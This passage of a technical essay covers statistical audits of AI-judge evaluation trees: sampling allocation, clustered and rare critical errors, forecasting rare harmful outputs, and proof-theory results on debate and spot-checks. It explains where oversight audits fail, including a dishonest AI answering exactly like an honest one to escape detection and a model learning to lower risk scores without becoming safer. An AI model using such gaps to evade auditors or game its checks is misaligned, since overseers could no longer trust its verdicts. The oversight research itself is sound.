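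Even if experts find no errors, they must check at least 34 final verdicts to establish the 8.5% bound, which takes 272 hours. Checking more claims can't replace these checks, because all the errors might be in the final verdicts.

Cutting the eight-hour check into eight one-hour steps wouldn't shorten the audit by itself, because each step would be a new node with its own chance of error and would need about 35 expert checks. Splitting saves time only when the pieces take less work in total than the original question. With these two faster designs, the audit takes about 35 times as long as checking one tree completely, however finely the tree is divided. One tree takes 17.2 hours here, and all 1,000 would take about 17,200, so a 605-hour audit does about 3.5% of the full work.

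Few published studies measure how long such checks take. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) timed people as they answered exam questions, then judged AI answers to such questions, then judged AI critiques of those answers. On one English-language exam, the time fell from 22.4 minutes for answering to 15.5 minutes for judging a critique, even though people had more to read. This is only weak evidence about how checking time varies between levels of a tree, because the 22.4 minutes were spent answering questions, not checking answers. The exam questions were also short and had known answers, whereas in a tree of research claims a higher node covers more material.

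Some nodes stay hard however well the tree divides the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites the task of judging how much one experiment reveals about whether a new AI agent is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Experts may disagree on such a question, but most proposals for recursive evaluation assume that one person can answer each small question correctly. If the final verdicts in the example needed three experts each instead of one, the uniform sample would take about 1,170 hours, 72% of them spent on final verdicts. The paper notes that splitting would still be worthwhile if the pieces were easier to judge correctly than the whole.

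### The cost-weighted rule

If experts expect to find errors and want the most precise estimate of how many there are, they should sample each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. Neyman (1934) showed that this is the best way to allocate a fixed number of draws, a result Chuprov had reached in 1923. Neyman's example was a survey of the Polish working class, in which some districts had many workers and others almost none, so sampling the same percentage of both would have been wasteful.

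Neyman assumed that every draw cost the same. Cochran's version allows for different costs. In a tree, the number of checks at a level should be proportional to

nodes per tree × standard deviation of errors / √(cost per check).

The square root comes from balancing the benefit of an extra hour of checking across levels. If a level has m nodes per tree, standard deviation S and n checks, it contributes m²S²/n to the variance of the estimate. One more check reduces this by about m²S²/n². If a check takes c hours, one more hour reduces it by about m²S²/(c n²). For a given total number of hours, the variance is lowest when this reduction per hour is the same at every level, which happens when n is proportional to mS/√c.

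For a node that either has a local error or doesn't, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The error rates in the example give:

| Level | Nodes per tree | Local error rate | Standard deviation | Cost per check | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim check | 25 | 0.2% | 0.045 | 10 minutes | 88% |
| Section verdict | 5 | 0.5% | 0.071 | 1 hour | 11% |
| Final verdict | 1 | 1% | 0.099 | 8 hours | 1% |

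Under the rule, 605 hours covers about 1,520 claim checks, 195 section checks and 20 final-verdict checks. This lowers the standard error of the estimated number of local errors from 4.9 per 100 reports with uniform sampling to 4.4. The experts could match the uniform sample's precision in 494 hours, 18% less time. With the checking times from the last section (two hours for a claim, half an hour for anything above it), the shares for claims, sections and final verdicts would be 55%, 35% and 10%.

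The savings are modest because error rates enter the rule through a square root, so a level with five times the error rate gets only just over twice as many checks per node. *Stratification*, a textbook chapter, calls the gain over proportional sampling in surveys generally "pretty small". The gain is larger when strata differ more. Cochran estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. Sampling the 16 largest cities and the other 48 in proportion to their numbers gives a standard error of 1.4 million people, while taking 12 from each group gives 1.0 million.

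Cochran's rule is the wrong one for an audit that finds no errors. Suppose the experts spend their 605 hours as it recommends and every check is clean. Twenty clean checks of final verdicts can't rule out a 14% error rate at that level, so the bound on wrong final verdicts rises from 8.5% to about 14%. The rule minimises the variance of an estimate, but when the experts find no errors, the bound depends on the level with the fewest checks per node in the tree. An audit that has to certify a bound should therefore sample each level in proportion to its number of nodes. Cochran's rule suits audits that measure an error rate the experts already know is above zero, for instance to track it from month to month.

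With unequal shares, the experts also need to weight their results by the inclusion probability, the chance that a given node is audited. If they check 20 of 1,000 final verdicts, each error they find there represents 50. If they check 1,520 of 25,000 claim checks, each error represents about 16. Without these weights, the estimate would mostly describe the claims. Methods that choose items for people to label more cleverly than at random don't always provide these probabilities. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven such methods for measuring how well an AI judge agrees with people, and gained up to 41% in precision over random choice. An audit still needs random draws with known probabilities if its bound has to hold whatever the errors look like.

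### Guessing the standard deviations

The rule depends on standard deviations that nobody knows before the audit. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can do worse than sampling in proportion to size, and recommended proportional sampling when there is no good basis for another allocation.

A pilot sample can supply the standard deviations, but its estimates are poor when errors are rare. If experts check 50 claims and the true error rate is 0.2%, they find no errors about 90% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the allocation rule sends no more checks to claims, even though that level has the most nodes. *TS-Neyman* (2026) tested such rules and found severe failures after small pilots, according to *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026). *TS-Neyman* proposes updating the allocation as results come in, using standard deviations drawn at random from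 the plausible range, so that a level with no errors so far still gets some checks.

The AI judge's own confidence can also guide where to spend audits. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used automatic scores to decide how many human labels each stratum should get. In one stratum, almost all the scores were close to 1, which implied that there was little left to learn, so the rule cut its share from 25 labels to five. That was too few, because the human judgements there varied a good deal. In an audit, this kind of failure takes checks away from the nodes where the judge is confident and wrong. A safer way to save human labels is to collect more human ratings for the types of work where AI verdicts predict those ratings poorly, as Kim (2026) proposes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*.

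### Errors that come in clusters

Errors in one report often have a common cause, such as a source that the AI judge misread and used for three claims. An expert who has found one of them learns less from finding the next. Survey statisticians express this as a design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of checks in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample, the number of unrelated checks that would be equally informative. For whole trees, m is 31. With a correlation of only 0.1 the design effect is 4, and 1,054 checks estimate the local error rate about as precisely as 264 scattered ones.

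Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in a score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the uncertainty in the scores of Anthropic's AI models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as unrelated and 1.34 when the calculation allowed for shared passages. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, the larger error is equivalent to having about a ninth as many unrelated questions.

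The two cheaper audits both support the 8.5% bound even if errors cluster within reports. In the uniform sample, the experts choose each node at random from all 31,000, so the number of errors they find follows the same formula whether the errors are scattered or clustered. In the whole-tree audit, the unit is the tree, so the experts have 34 independent results regardless of how the errors inside a tree are related.

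The two designs respond differently when errors cluster in a few reports. Suppose that nine of the 1,000 reports contain ten local errors each and the others contain none. At most 0.9% of the final verdicts are then wrong. A uniform sample of 1,092 nodes would have only about a 4% chance of finding no errors, because there are 90 to find. The whole-tree audit would have about a 73% chance, because only nine reports contain errors. Where experts suspect that errors cluster, auditing whole trees is the better choice. Experts can also reuse their reading of a report from one check to the next. However, 34 trees give a poor picture of how common each kind of local error is.

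Causes that reach across reports are harder to deal with. If the AI judge always misreads one popular database, the errors will turn up in every report that cites it. A random sample still gives a valid limit for the 1,000 reports it came from. It gives no such guarantee for next month's reports, which may cite the database twice as often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the extreme case in which every result shares one cause. To get an effective sample of n₀, an audit needs

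n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

checks. For an effective sample of 1,092, a correlation of 0.0005 raises the number to about 2,400, and with a correlation of 0.001 no number is enough. In the data that the paper examined, votes by people comparing chatbots, correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference. That is reassuring about voters, but it says little about a single AI judge that makes every decision in the tree.

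Asking the same judge again adds little new evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had each model rate every item ten times. Those ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the prompt. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, an unlimited number would have been worth only 1.13.

When experts estimate error rates from clustered checks, the effective sample size is useful for planning but unsafe in the final calculation. Kaur points out that the exact binomial formula requires a whole number of independent trials, which an effective sample size is not. It is better to use a model that describes the clusters directly, such as the beta-binomial, which lets the error rate vary between clusters. In simulations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found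 that only a Bayesian model of this general kind maintained its stated confidence level at every sample size.

Anyone reporting an audit also has to state what unit they are counting. Kaur's example is the published safety report for Anthropic's Claude 2, according to which the model produced a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't include the number of harmful responses. Readers could work out how often a prompt led to a harmful response, but not how often a response was harmful, which is the rate a user would experience. Similarly, "no errors in 1,054 checks" supports a different conclusion if the checks came from 34 reports than if they came from a thousand.

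## Rare errors with large consequences

The bounds so far count every local error equally, but a few errors may do nearly all the harm. For example, an AI judge does little harm by accepting a wrong publication date, but someone could die if it accepts a drug dose that is ten times too high. An audit can show that local errors are rare on average and still miss every error as serious as the wrong dose. Experts are more likely to catch serious errors by checking high-stakes nodes more often, but only if they can tell which nodes those are.

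### Ten critical errors among 31,000 nodes

Suppose that 10 of the 31,000 nodes contain a critical error, meaning a local error that could lead to serious harm. A uniform audit of 1,092 nodes covers 3.5% of the nodes, so each critical error escapes it with probability 0.965. The chance that all ten escape is

0.965^10 ≈ 0.70.

The experts would have to check about 8,000 nodes, a quarter of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten errors. The audit's guarantee still holds, because a clean sample of 1,092 nodes only rules out error rates above 0.274%, or about 85 nodes.

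When critical errors are rare, an audit that finds none should change beliefs only slightly. Someone who thought it equally likely that there were ten critical errors or none would still put the chance of ten at 41% after such an audit. Kaur measures evidence this way, by how far a result shifts the odds between two hypotheses. A test of 520 prompts might have to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from half that rate. A clean result then provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful response. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and half that, the result with one harmful response provides about 26 times as much evidence as the clean one. Even a clean test of 100,000 prompts could not halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. For errors this rare, an audit is useful mainly if it has a good chance of finding one.

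### Sampling in proportion to stakes

Financial auditors have the same problem, because a few large transactions can account for most of a company's money. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor draws individual dollars at random and checks the transaction each dollar belongs to, so a $10,000 sale is a hundred times as likely to come up as a $100 sale.

The same method works on a tree if someone can put a number on the stakes at each node. Suppose a developer rates 1,000 nodes at 100 points each, because a wrong verdict there could endanger a patient, and the other 30,000 at 1 point each, for a total of 130,000 points. The experts draw 1,092 points at random, about 840 of them at high-stakes nodes. Some nodes come up more than once, so the experts check only about 820 different nodes. If they find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that wrong verdicts account for at most 0.274% of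 the points, or 356. At most three high-stakes verdicts could then be wrong. If a uniform audit found no errors, there could still be about 85 wrong verdicts, and all of them might be at high-stakes nodes, which would add up to 8,500 points.

When the experts find an error, they divide its size by the node's inclusion probability. This makes the estimated total correct on average, as long as every node has a nonzero inclusion probability. For example, an error of size 1 at a node with a 2% inclusion probability counts as 50 if the experts draw the node and 0 if they don't, which averages to 0.02 × 50 = 1.

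Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, apply this correction to accounts. Let π be a transaction's share of all the recorded money, f the fraction of its value that is misstated, and q its chance of being the next one drawn. Each draw then gives an estimate of the misstated share of the whole:

Z = f × π / q.

When the auditor draws transactions in proportion to recorded value, the sampling probability, q, equals the transaction's share of total recorded value, π, so Z equals the misstated fraction, f, and lies between 0 and 1. If the auditor instead draws uniformly, one misstated large transaction can produce a very large Z, which makes the estimate unstable. In simulations, drawing by value gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform drawing in all four settings, including those where small transactions had larger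 misstated fractions. The advantage was greatest when only a few transactions were large.

Ideally, an auditor would draw transactions in proportion to π × f, the misstated money, because Z would then be the same on every draw and the estimate would have no variance. This would require knowing f for every transaction, which would make the audit unnecessary. In practice, the auditor has to guess where the errors are, from the stakes or from some other sign of risk.

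### A screen that may be wrong

Suppose that the developer has a screen, perhaps a language model that looks for claims about doses and safety, and that it flags 1,000 nodes. These hold 8 of the 10 critical errors. The experts spend half of their 1,092 checks on the flagged nodes and half on the other 30,000. A flagged node escapes the audit with probability 454 / 1,000, so the chance of missing all eight errors is about

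0.454^8 ≈ 0.002.

With the same number of checks, the chance that the experts find no critical errors falls from 70% to about 0.2%, and the average number they find rises from 0.35 to 4.4.

Without weights, finding 4.4 errors in 1,092 checks would give an estimate of about 125 critical errors in the whole tree set, which has only ten. With weights, each error found among the flagged nodes counts as about 1.8 errors, and each one found elsewhere counts as 55. The weighted estimate is right on average but varies widely. About 96% of the time, the experts find neither of the two errors in unflagged nodes, and the estimate is near eight. Otherwise, it rises by 55 or more.

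The benefit depends on how accurate the screen is. The table shows the chance that the experts find none of the ten critical errors under three ways of allocating 1,092 checks.

| Where the critical errors are | Uniform audit | Half on flagged nodes | All 1,000 flagged nodes, 92 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 flagged, 2 elsewhere | 70% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Scattered at random | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| None flagged | 70% | 83% | 97% |

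A screen that flags nodes at random doesn't reduce the chance of detection, but one that flags the wrong nodes does, and the reduction grows as the experts trust the screen more. This could easily happen if the screen is a language model that misreads the same claims as the AI judge, because it would then fail to flag them.

Using the screen also leaves the experts less able to rule out errors in the unflagged nodes. If they make 546 checks among the 30,000 unflagged nodes and find no critical errors, there could still be about 160 there, compared with about 85 in all 31,000 nodes after a uniform audit that finds none. The possible number of errors roughly doubles because the sample of unflagged nodes is halved. If the experts checked only flagged nodes, they could not put any limit on the number of errors in the rest, however they weighted the results.

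Shekhar and colleagues use AI risk scores to select items for audit only when each score is guaranteed to be within a known percentage of the true misstated fraction. An item's chance of selection can then be proportional to its recorded value times its score. Without that guarantee, the chance is proportional to recorded value alone, and the scores are used only afterwards, to make the estimate more precise through a correction that averages zero. The correction shrinks when the scores turn out not to predict what the auditor finds. An audit of nodes has no recorded values to fall back on, so it needs a substantial uniform sample to protect against a bad screen.

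### The CyberGym label review

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce a known software vulnerability. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined whether each task's description, patch and program versions all concern the same defect. A language model labelled every task in two separate rounds, and the rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. Two reviewers independently checked 90 of those 1,400 without seeing the labels. Ding and Wu sampled the 90 by category, taking a larger share from the categories the model had marked as inconsistent.

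| Label | Tasks | Checked | Share checked | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Defect matching the description remains in the "fixed" version | 149 | 25 | 17% | 2 |
| Description and patch both concern another defect | 98 | 18 | 18% | 0 |
| Only the description or only the patch is wrong | 19 | 7 | 37% | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 90 | 6.4% | 2 |

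The raw error rate is 2 in 90, or 2.2%. Weighting by category size lowers it to 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels, because both errors came from a category that the reviewers had sampled heavily. Ding and Wu rightly do not treat 0.85% as an upper limit, since the categories with no errors in the sample may still contain some.

Missed errors matter most in the largest category, the 1,134 tasks labeled "no inconsistency found". The reviewers checked 40 of these and found no errors, but the exact upper limit on the error rate for 0 out of 40 is 7.2% (Ding and Wu use the rule of three and get 7.5%). At that rate, the model would have missed a flaw in about 80 of the 1,134 tasks in both rounds, a large addition to the 338 inconsistent tasks that the whole audit reported. If the reviewers had sampled every category at the same rate, about 73 of their 90 checks would have been in this one, and finding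 no errors would have lowered the limit to 4%.

The design was better suited to measuring how many of the flaws the model reported were not real. Both errors that the reviewers found were false alarms, and the heavy sampling made it possible to find and correct them. But in a benchmark, as in the example of the 1,000 reports, a missed flaw probably does more damage than a false alarm, because someone will look into the false alarm. An audit aimed at missed flaws would have put more of its checks where the model had found nothing.

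### What an error can cost

Unlike a transaction in a financial audit, a node has no recorded value before the audit starts, and the consequence of an error there depends on the other verdicts in the tree. A wrongly accepted claim does no harm in a report that fails anyway, but it may be the only reason an unsound report passes. Nobody can distinguish these cases until the judges have finished.

For this reason it's better to draw the sample after the tree is complete. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 reports pass, and the developer is worried only about unsound reports that pass. Every wrong final verdict comes with a local error in the same tree, so the errors behind unsound passes all lie in the 3,100 nodes of the passing reports. If ten of those nodes contain critical errors, a random audit of 1,092 nodes has about a 1.3% chance of missing all ten. This gain doesn't depend on a screen, because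 the records show which reports passed. It shrinks as more reports pass, and this kind of audit doesn't measure how many sound reports the judges rejected.

An auditor who knows which reports passed still doesn't know how much harm each one could do, because that depends on who reads it and what they do next. An expert could estimate each report's stakes from its subject, but a wrong estimate would distort the audit in the same way as a bad screen.

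To bound the expected loss, the experts also need a cap on the loss from a single error. Suppose exactly one node contains an error, which causes a loss of L. A uniform audit of 1,092 nodes misses it 96.5% of the time. The average loss per report is L / 1,000, and a clean audit puts no limit on L. If no error can cause a loss greater than C, a clean uniform audit implies, at 95% confidence, that there are at most about 85 errors and that the total loss is at most about 85 × C. In the points example, the ratings of 1 and 100 served as caps.

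Shekhar and colleagues consider accounts of money that a company should have received. The most the company can lose on a sale is the amount it recorded, so f never exceeds 1. This cap would fail for a sale of $10,000 that someone had recorded as $100, and sampling by recorded value would be unlikely to select that sale. The equivalent in a tree is a node rated at 1 point whose error turns out to be fatal.

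A developer may be able to cap losses from outside the evaluation, for instance by limiting how much money anyone can commit based on a passing report, or by requiring a doctor's approval before a patient receives a dose. The audit then has to cover only losses below the cap, but the developer also needs evidence that the cap works.

A bound on the probability of errors doesn't account for how harmful they are. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that a system's next output fails in a way that testers haven't yet seen. The bound stays valid even if testers recalculate it after every test and stop when it is low enough. An audit could use it for kinds of error that no expert has yet come across. But the bound treats all failures alike, so a very unlikely new kind of failure adds almost nothing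 to it, even if that failure would be catastrophic.

### Forecasting failures beyond the sample

Research on language models has tried to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a test. One approach is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time, so that every query has some probability p of producing a harmful answer. A query with p = 0.001 will usually look safe in a single trial, but p still shows how close it comes to failure. The method has three steps:

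1. Estimate p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
3. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among a much larger number of queries.

One test of this forecasting method used queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores produced more than twice as many of them.

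These tests drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, and they note that a forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. According to their analysis, this can happen when a rare kind of input carries most of the risk and the test set contains none of it, because the forecast then reflects only the common inputs. In one of their experiments, strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually had none, while a set of 891 usually had at least one. A better forecasting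 method wouldn't help if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

They propose training the model so that its failures follow the line more closely, which reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, so testers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

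Another approach makes rare failures more common, then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. This is the same correction as dividing by the inclusion probability, and it likewise requires that the unsafe version can produce every answer the original can. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered and repeatedly shifts sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards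 a failure.

Angell and colleagues also found that the probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on a question's wording. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one harmful question, but the probability rose to 28% when another model reworded the question without trying to trick Llama. Checking a sample of evaluation nodes may similarly miss errors, since an AI judge that handles one phrasing of a claim correctly may fail on another.

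Extrapolation is also hard to check, because no one has seen the cases that would test it. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes evaluating it as extremely difficult in practice, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the study of rare events in language models is still at a very early stage.

An auditor could borrow the idea by running the AI judge many times on each node. The share of runs that contradict the recorded verdict would show how close the judge came to a different verdict, and the auditor could extrapolate from the nodes where that share is highest. This might work for errors on nodes where the verdict varies between runs. But if the judge misreads a dosage table the same way every time, no run will contradict the wrong verdict, and the node will appear to be among the least likely to contain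 an error.

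## What proof theory says about random spot-checks

Since the 1990s, complexity theorists have known how to rewrite a long proof so that a reader who looks at a few random bits will probably notice any error. This would help auditors of evaluation trees, because an ordinary random sample usually misses a single fatal error. But the rewriting needs a formula for every step, and we have no formula for expert judgement. If a tree uses strict aggregation and the auditor can't trust any AI system, experts must check almost every node before the auditor can be confident in a particular verdict. Far fewer checks are enough if an opponent points out the faulty step, or if the verdict would stay the same despite a certain share of wrong answers.

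### Checking a proof by reading a few bits

In this branch of computer science, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The prover has a lot of computing power and may lie, while the verifier has little. The PCP theorem, named after probabilistically checkable proofs, is one of the field's central results. Arora and Safra published part of the proof in 1998, and Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy published the rest the same year. It covers every problem whose solutions are quick to check once someone has found them, such as a timetable without clashes. The prover can rewrite any such solution in a longer form with three properties:

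1. The verifier reads a fixed number of bits at random places, however long the proof is.
2. A correct proof always passes.
3. If the statement is false, whatever the prover writes fails at least half the time.

A false statement has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten independent rounds of checking. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that reading as few as three bits gives a useful check.

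The rewriting spreads every error over nearly the whole text. Take the 31 verdicts on one research report, written as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Working modulo the prime number 1,009, exactly one polynomial of degree 30 or less has these values at the points 0 to 30. The prover writes out its value at all 1,009 points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 30 points, so changing a single verdict changes at least 979 of the 1,009 entries. Comparing the original and changed tables at one random point would therefore reveal the change at least 97% of the time, compared with about 3% for the original lists of 31 verdicts.

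The verifier has no correct table to compare with, so the rewriting also turns the rules of the proof into equations. "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which give the right results when x and y are 0 or 1. The resulting equation between polynomials holds at every point if every step follows the rules but fails at almost every point if even one step breaks them, so a test at one random point will probably expose an error. The full construction also tests whether the table comes from a polynomial, and adds further layers of encoding so that the verifier reads only a constant number of bits.

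An ordinary evaluation tree has no such redundancy. If one node out of 31 contains a fatal error, a random local check has a 1 in 31 chance of finding it, and reaching a 95% chance takes 30 checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule against one randomly chosen requirement out of J. If the schedule has a conflict, the check is guaranteed only a 1/J chance of finding it. Some tasks have structure that makes random checks more effective. Freivalds's method tests whether two large matrices were multiplied correctly by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector, which exposes even one wrong entry at least half the time.

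### Why expert judgement doesn't fit

A polynomial for "x and y" can be evaluated at x = 5 and y = 7, although neither number is a truth value, and the verifier does nearly all its checking at such points. A claim check is undefined at those points, because an expert can judge whether a trial supports a claim about a drug but not whether it supports the number 5.

Spreading the errors by hand instead would not reduce the expert's work. An auditor could toss a coin for each of a report's 25 claims to decide whether it goes into a group, then ask an expert whether the AI judge made an odd number of mistakes in that group. If the judge made any mistakes in the report, the answer is yes exactly half the time. But to answer, the expert has to check every claim in the group, about 12 or 13 of them, and checking that many random claims already finds a single error half the time.

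Theorists model this kind of judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A result relativises if it still holds when both the prover and the verifier can consult any oracle. The PCP theorem does not relativise. Neither does IP = PSPACE, a 1992 theorem showing that a verifier can check any computation that uses a moderate amount of memory by questioning a single prover, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors point out that both theorems are false for computations that include a black box.

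The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. People can answer questions about an AI system's work, but nobody can write a human checker as a circuit and convert it into polynomials. The rule matters less for steps that a program can check, such as a sum or a formal proof, because those checks can be written as formulas.

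Relativisation can also be impossible. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no interactive proof relativises for all computations, according to Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*. The difficulty lies in unstable computations, whose output depends on every answer being right. A simplified version of the argument works for a strict tree with 31 nodes, if the expert's answer at one node gives no information about the others:

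1. Suppose that all 31 verdicts are right and the report deserves to pass. An honest AI system answers the auditor's questions, and the auditor accepts the report.
2. Now suppose that one verdict, at a random node, is wrong. A dishonest AI system can answer exactly as the honest one did.
3. The auditor can notice the difference only by asking an expert about that node. With r expert checks, the chance of doing so is at most r / 31.
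4. For a 95% chance, r has to be at least 30.

A plain random sample of 30 nodes reaches this limit, so a cleverer way of questioning the AI system wouldn't help. The audits of about 1,100 nodes calculated earlier need only about one check per report because they bound the share of wrong verdicts among 1,000 reports, without certifying any individual report.

### An opponent who finds the error

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. The impossibility argument no longer applies, because an opponent who knows which node is wrong can name it, and the auditor doesn't have to search for it down the tree from a wrong final verdict. Results about debate also relativise, so with two competing provers a verifier can again check any computation that uses a moderate amount of memory, whatever the oracle.

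The original theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires and still wins against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. For a computation with T steps that uses S units of memory, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T and the verifier about S log T. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. In their example, an AI system writes a legal contract and a human rater sees a fixed number of its sentences. This is a demanding case because a single misplaced comma in a contract or law has cost companies and governments millions.

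Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the verifier has to read. (One of the paper's authors is Mario Szegedy, who also helped prove the PCP theorem.) Their protocol has three steps:

1. Alice, who claims that the answer is 0, writes down the output of every gate in the computation. Each gate combines two inputs.
2. Bob either accepts this or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
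3. The verifier reads the name of the gate, its claimed output and its two inputs, and checks that one gate. If Bob named the final gate and Alice wrote 1 there, Alice has contradicted herself and loses.

Naming a gate takes log₂(size) bits, so the verifier reads log₂(size) + 3 bits, or about 8 bits for 31 gates and 18 bits for 31,000. No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on all n bits of the input. A verifier that reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on what it has already read, can reach only about 2^ℓ different positions, so it must read at least about log₂ n bits.

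In an evaluation tree, step 3 is a local check by an expert, and the bit count is a poor guide to how long it takes. With the checking times assumed earlier, it might take ten minutes if Bob names a claim, or eight hours if he names the final verdict. Still, one check settles the dispute, and reports that Bob accepts need no check.

For this to work, the opponent has to find an error whenever there is one that matters. The 2026 analysis guarantees this by assuming both debaters are all-powerful. In the 2023 model, the honest debater is less powerful but needs human judgements along the way, which in practice it would have to predict from its training. Chen and colleagues also list the assumptions that the two systems have equal abilities, that training gives them the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. Debate also fails if the argument contains a flaw that neither side can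 locate.

A random audit can test part of this. Suppose the opponent objects to 85 of the 1,000 reports and accepts the other 915. If experts then check random nodes in the accepted reports, any local error they find is one the opponent missed or ignored. If they find none in a large enough sample, the usual bound on wrong final verdicts holds for those reports whether or not the opponent is trustworthy.

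### Verdicts that survive some wrong answers

Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the opponent and instead restrict the kind of computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change the next question, and they then judge the next answer against the new question. An answer therefore counts as wrong only if it is wrong given everything before it, which is the same rule as for a local check.

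If the output of a robust computation is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, and random checks will find one quickly. The auditor needs about 3/ε clean checks for 95% confidence. With ε = 10%, 29 checks are enough, whether the tree has a thousand nodes or a million. Sampling saves less work in small trees. In a tree with 31 nodes, a wrong verdict would require at least four wrong nodes, and the auditor would have to check 16 nodes to have a 95% chance of finding one.

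The auditor also has to know that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result, and that the recorded questions are the ones the evaluation would have asked. Checking this directly would take too much computation when the evaluation is very long, so the protocol of Chen and colleagues has the prover demonstrate it. The protocol requires on the order of 1/ε questions to the oracle if no question depends on earlier answers, and d/ε if the questions come in d levels that depend on one another. A cryptographic version needs only on the order of 1/ε questions in both cases, but is secure only against provers with limited computing power. In the example tree, a short program could recompute the pass rule from the stored record, so the expert checks would be the only substantial work.

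Robustness would also reduce the number of checks needed to audit all 1,000 reports. If a wrong final verdict requires at least four local errors, 85 wrong verdicts require at least 340. To support the 8.5% bound, a uniform sample then only has to rule out 340 or more errors among 31,000 nodes, which takes 272 clean checks instead of 1,092.

Making a tree robust in the first place is much harder. The pass rule in the example is strict, so it isn't robust at all. Even with a more tolerant rule at every level, a single mistake in the final verdict would be enough to make the result wrong if an AI judge decides it. In the theory, only the oracle's answers can be wrong and the steps that combine them are exact, so a robust tree needs a program to combine the verdicts above the leaves.

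Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces scattered mistakes, but it does little for a strict tree under their definition. Suppose five judges vote on each of the 25 claims. Three wrong votes on the same claim are enough to change the final verdict, which is 2.4% of the 125 answers, compared with 4% (one answer in 25) for a single judge. Voting has lowered the share of wrong answers needed to change the verdict, so an auditor sampling individual answers would need more checks. A PCP avoids this because its encoding mixes the answers to different questions instead of only copying each one.

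Even with majority voting at every level, a tree becomes less robust as it gets deeper. Overturning a unanimous vote of 25 claims takes 13 wrong answers, or 52%. If the claims are split into five sections of five, and a majority decides first within each section and then among the sections, nine wrong answers are enough (36%), three in each of three sections. With four levels of five-way votes, 81 wrong answers out of 625 can be enough, or 13%. Closer votes can be overturned by fewer wrong answers.

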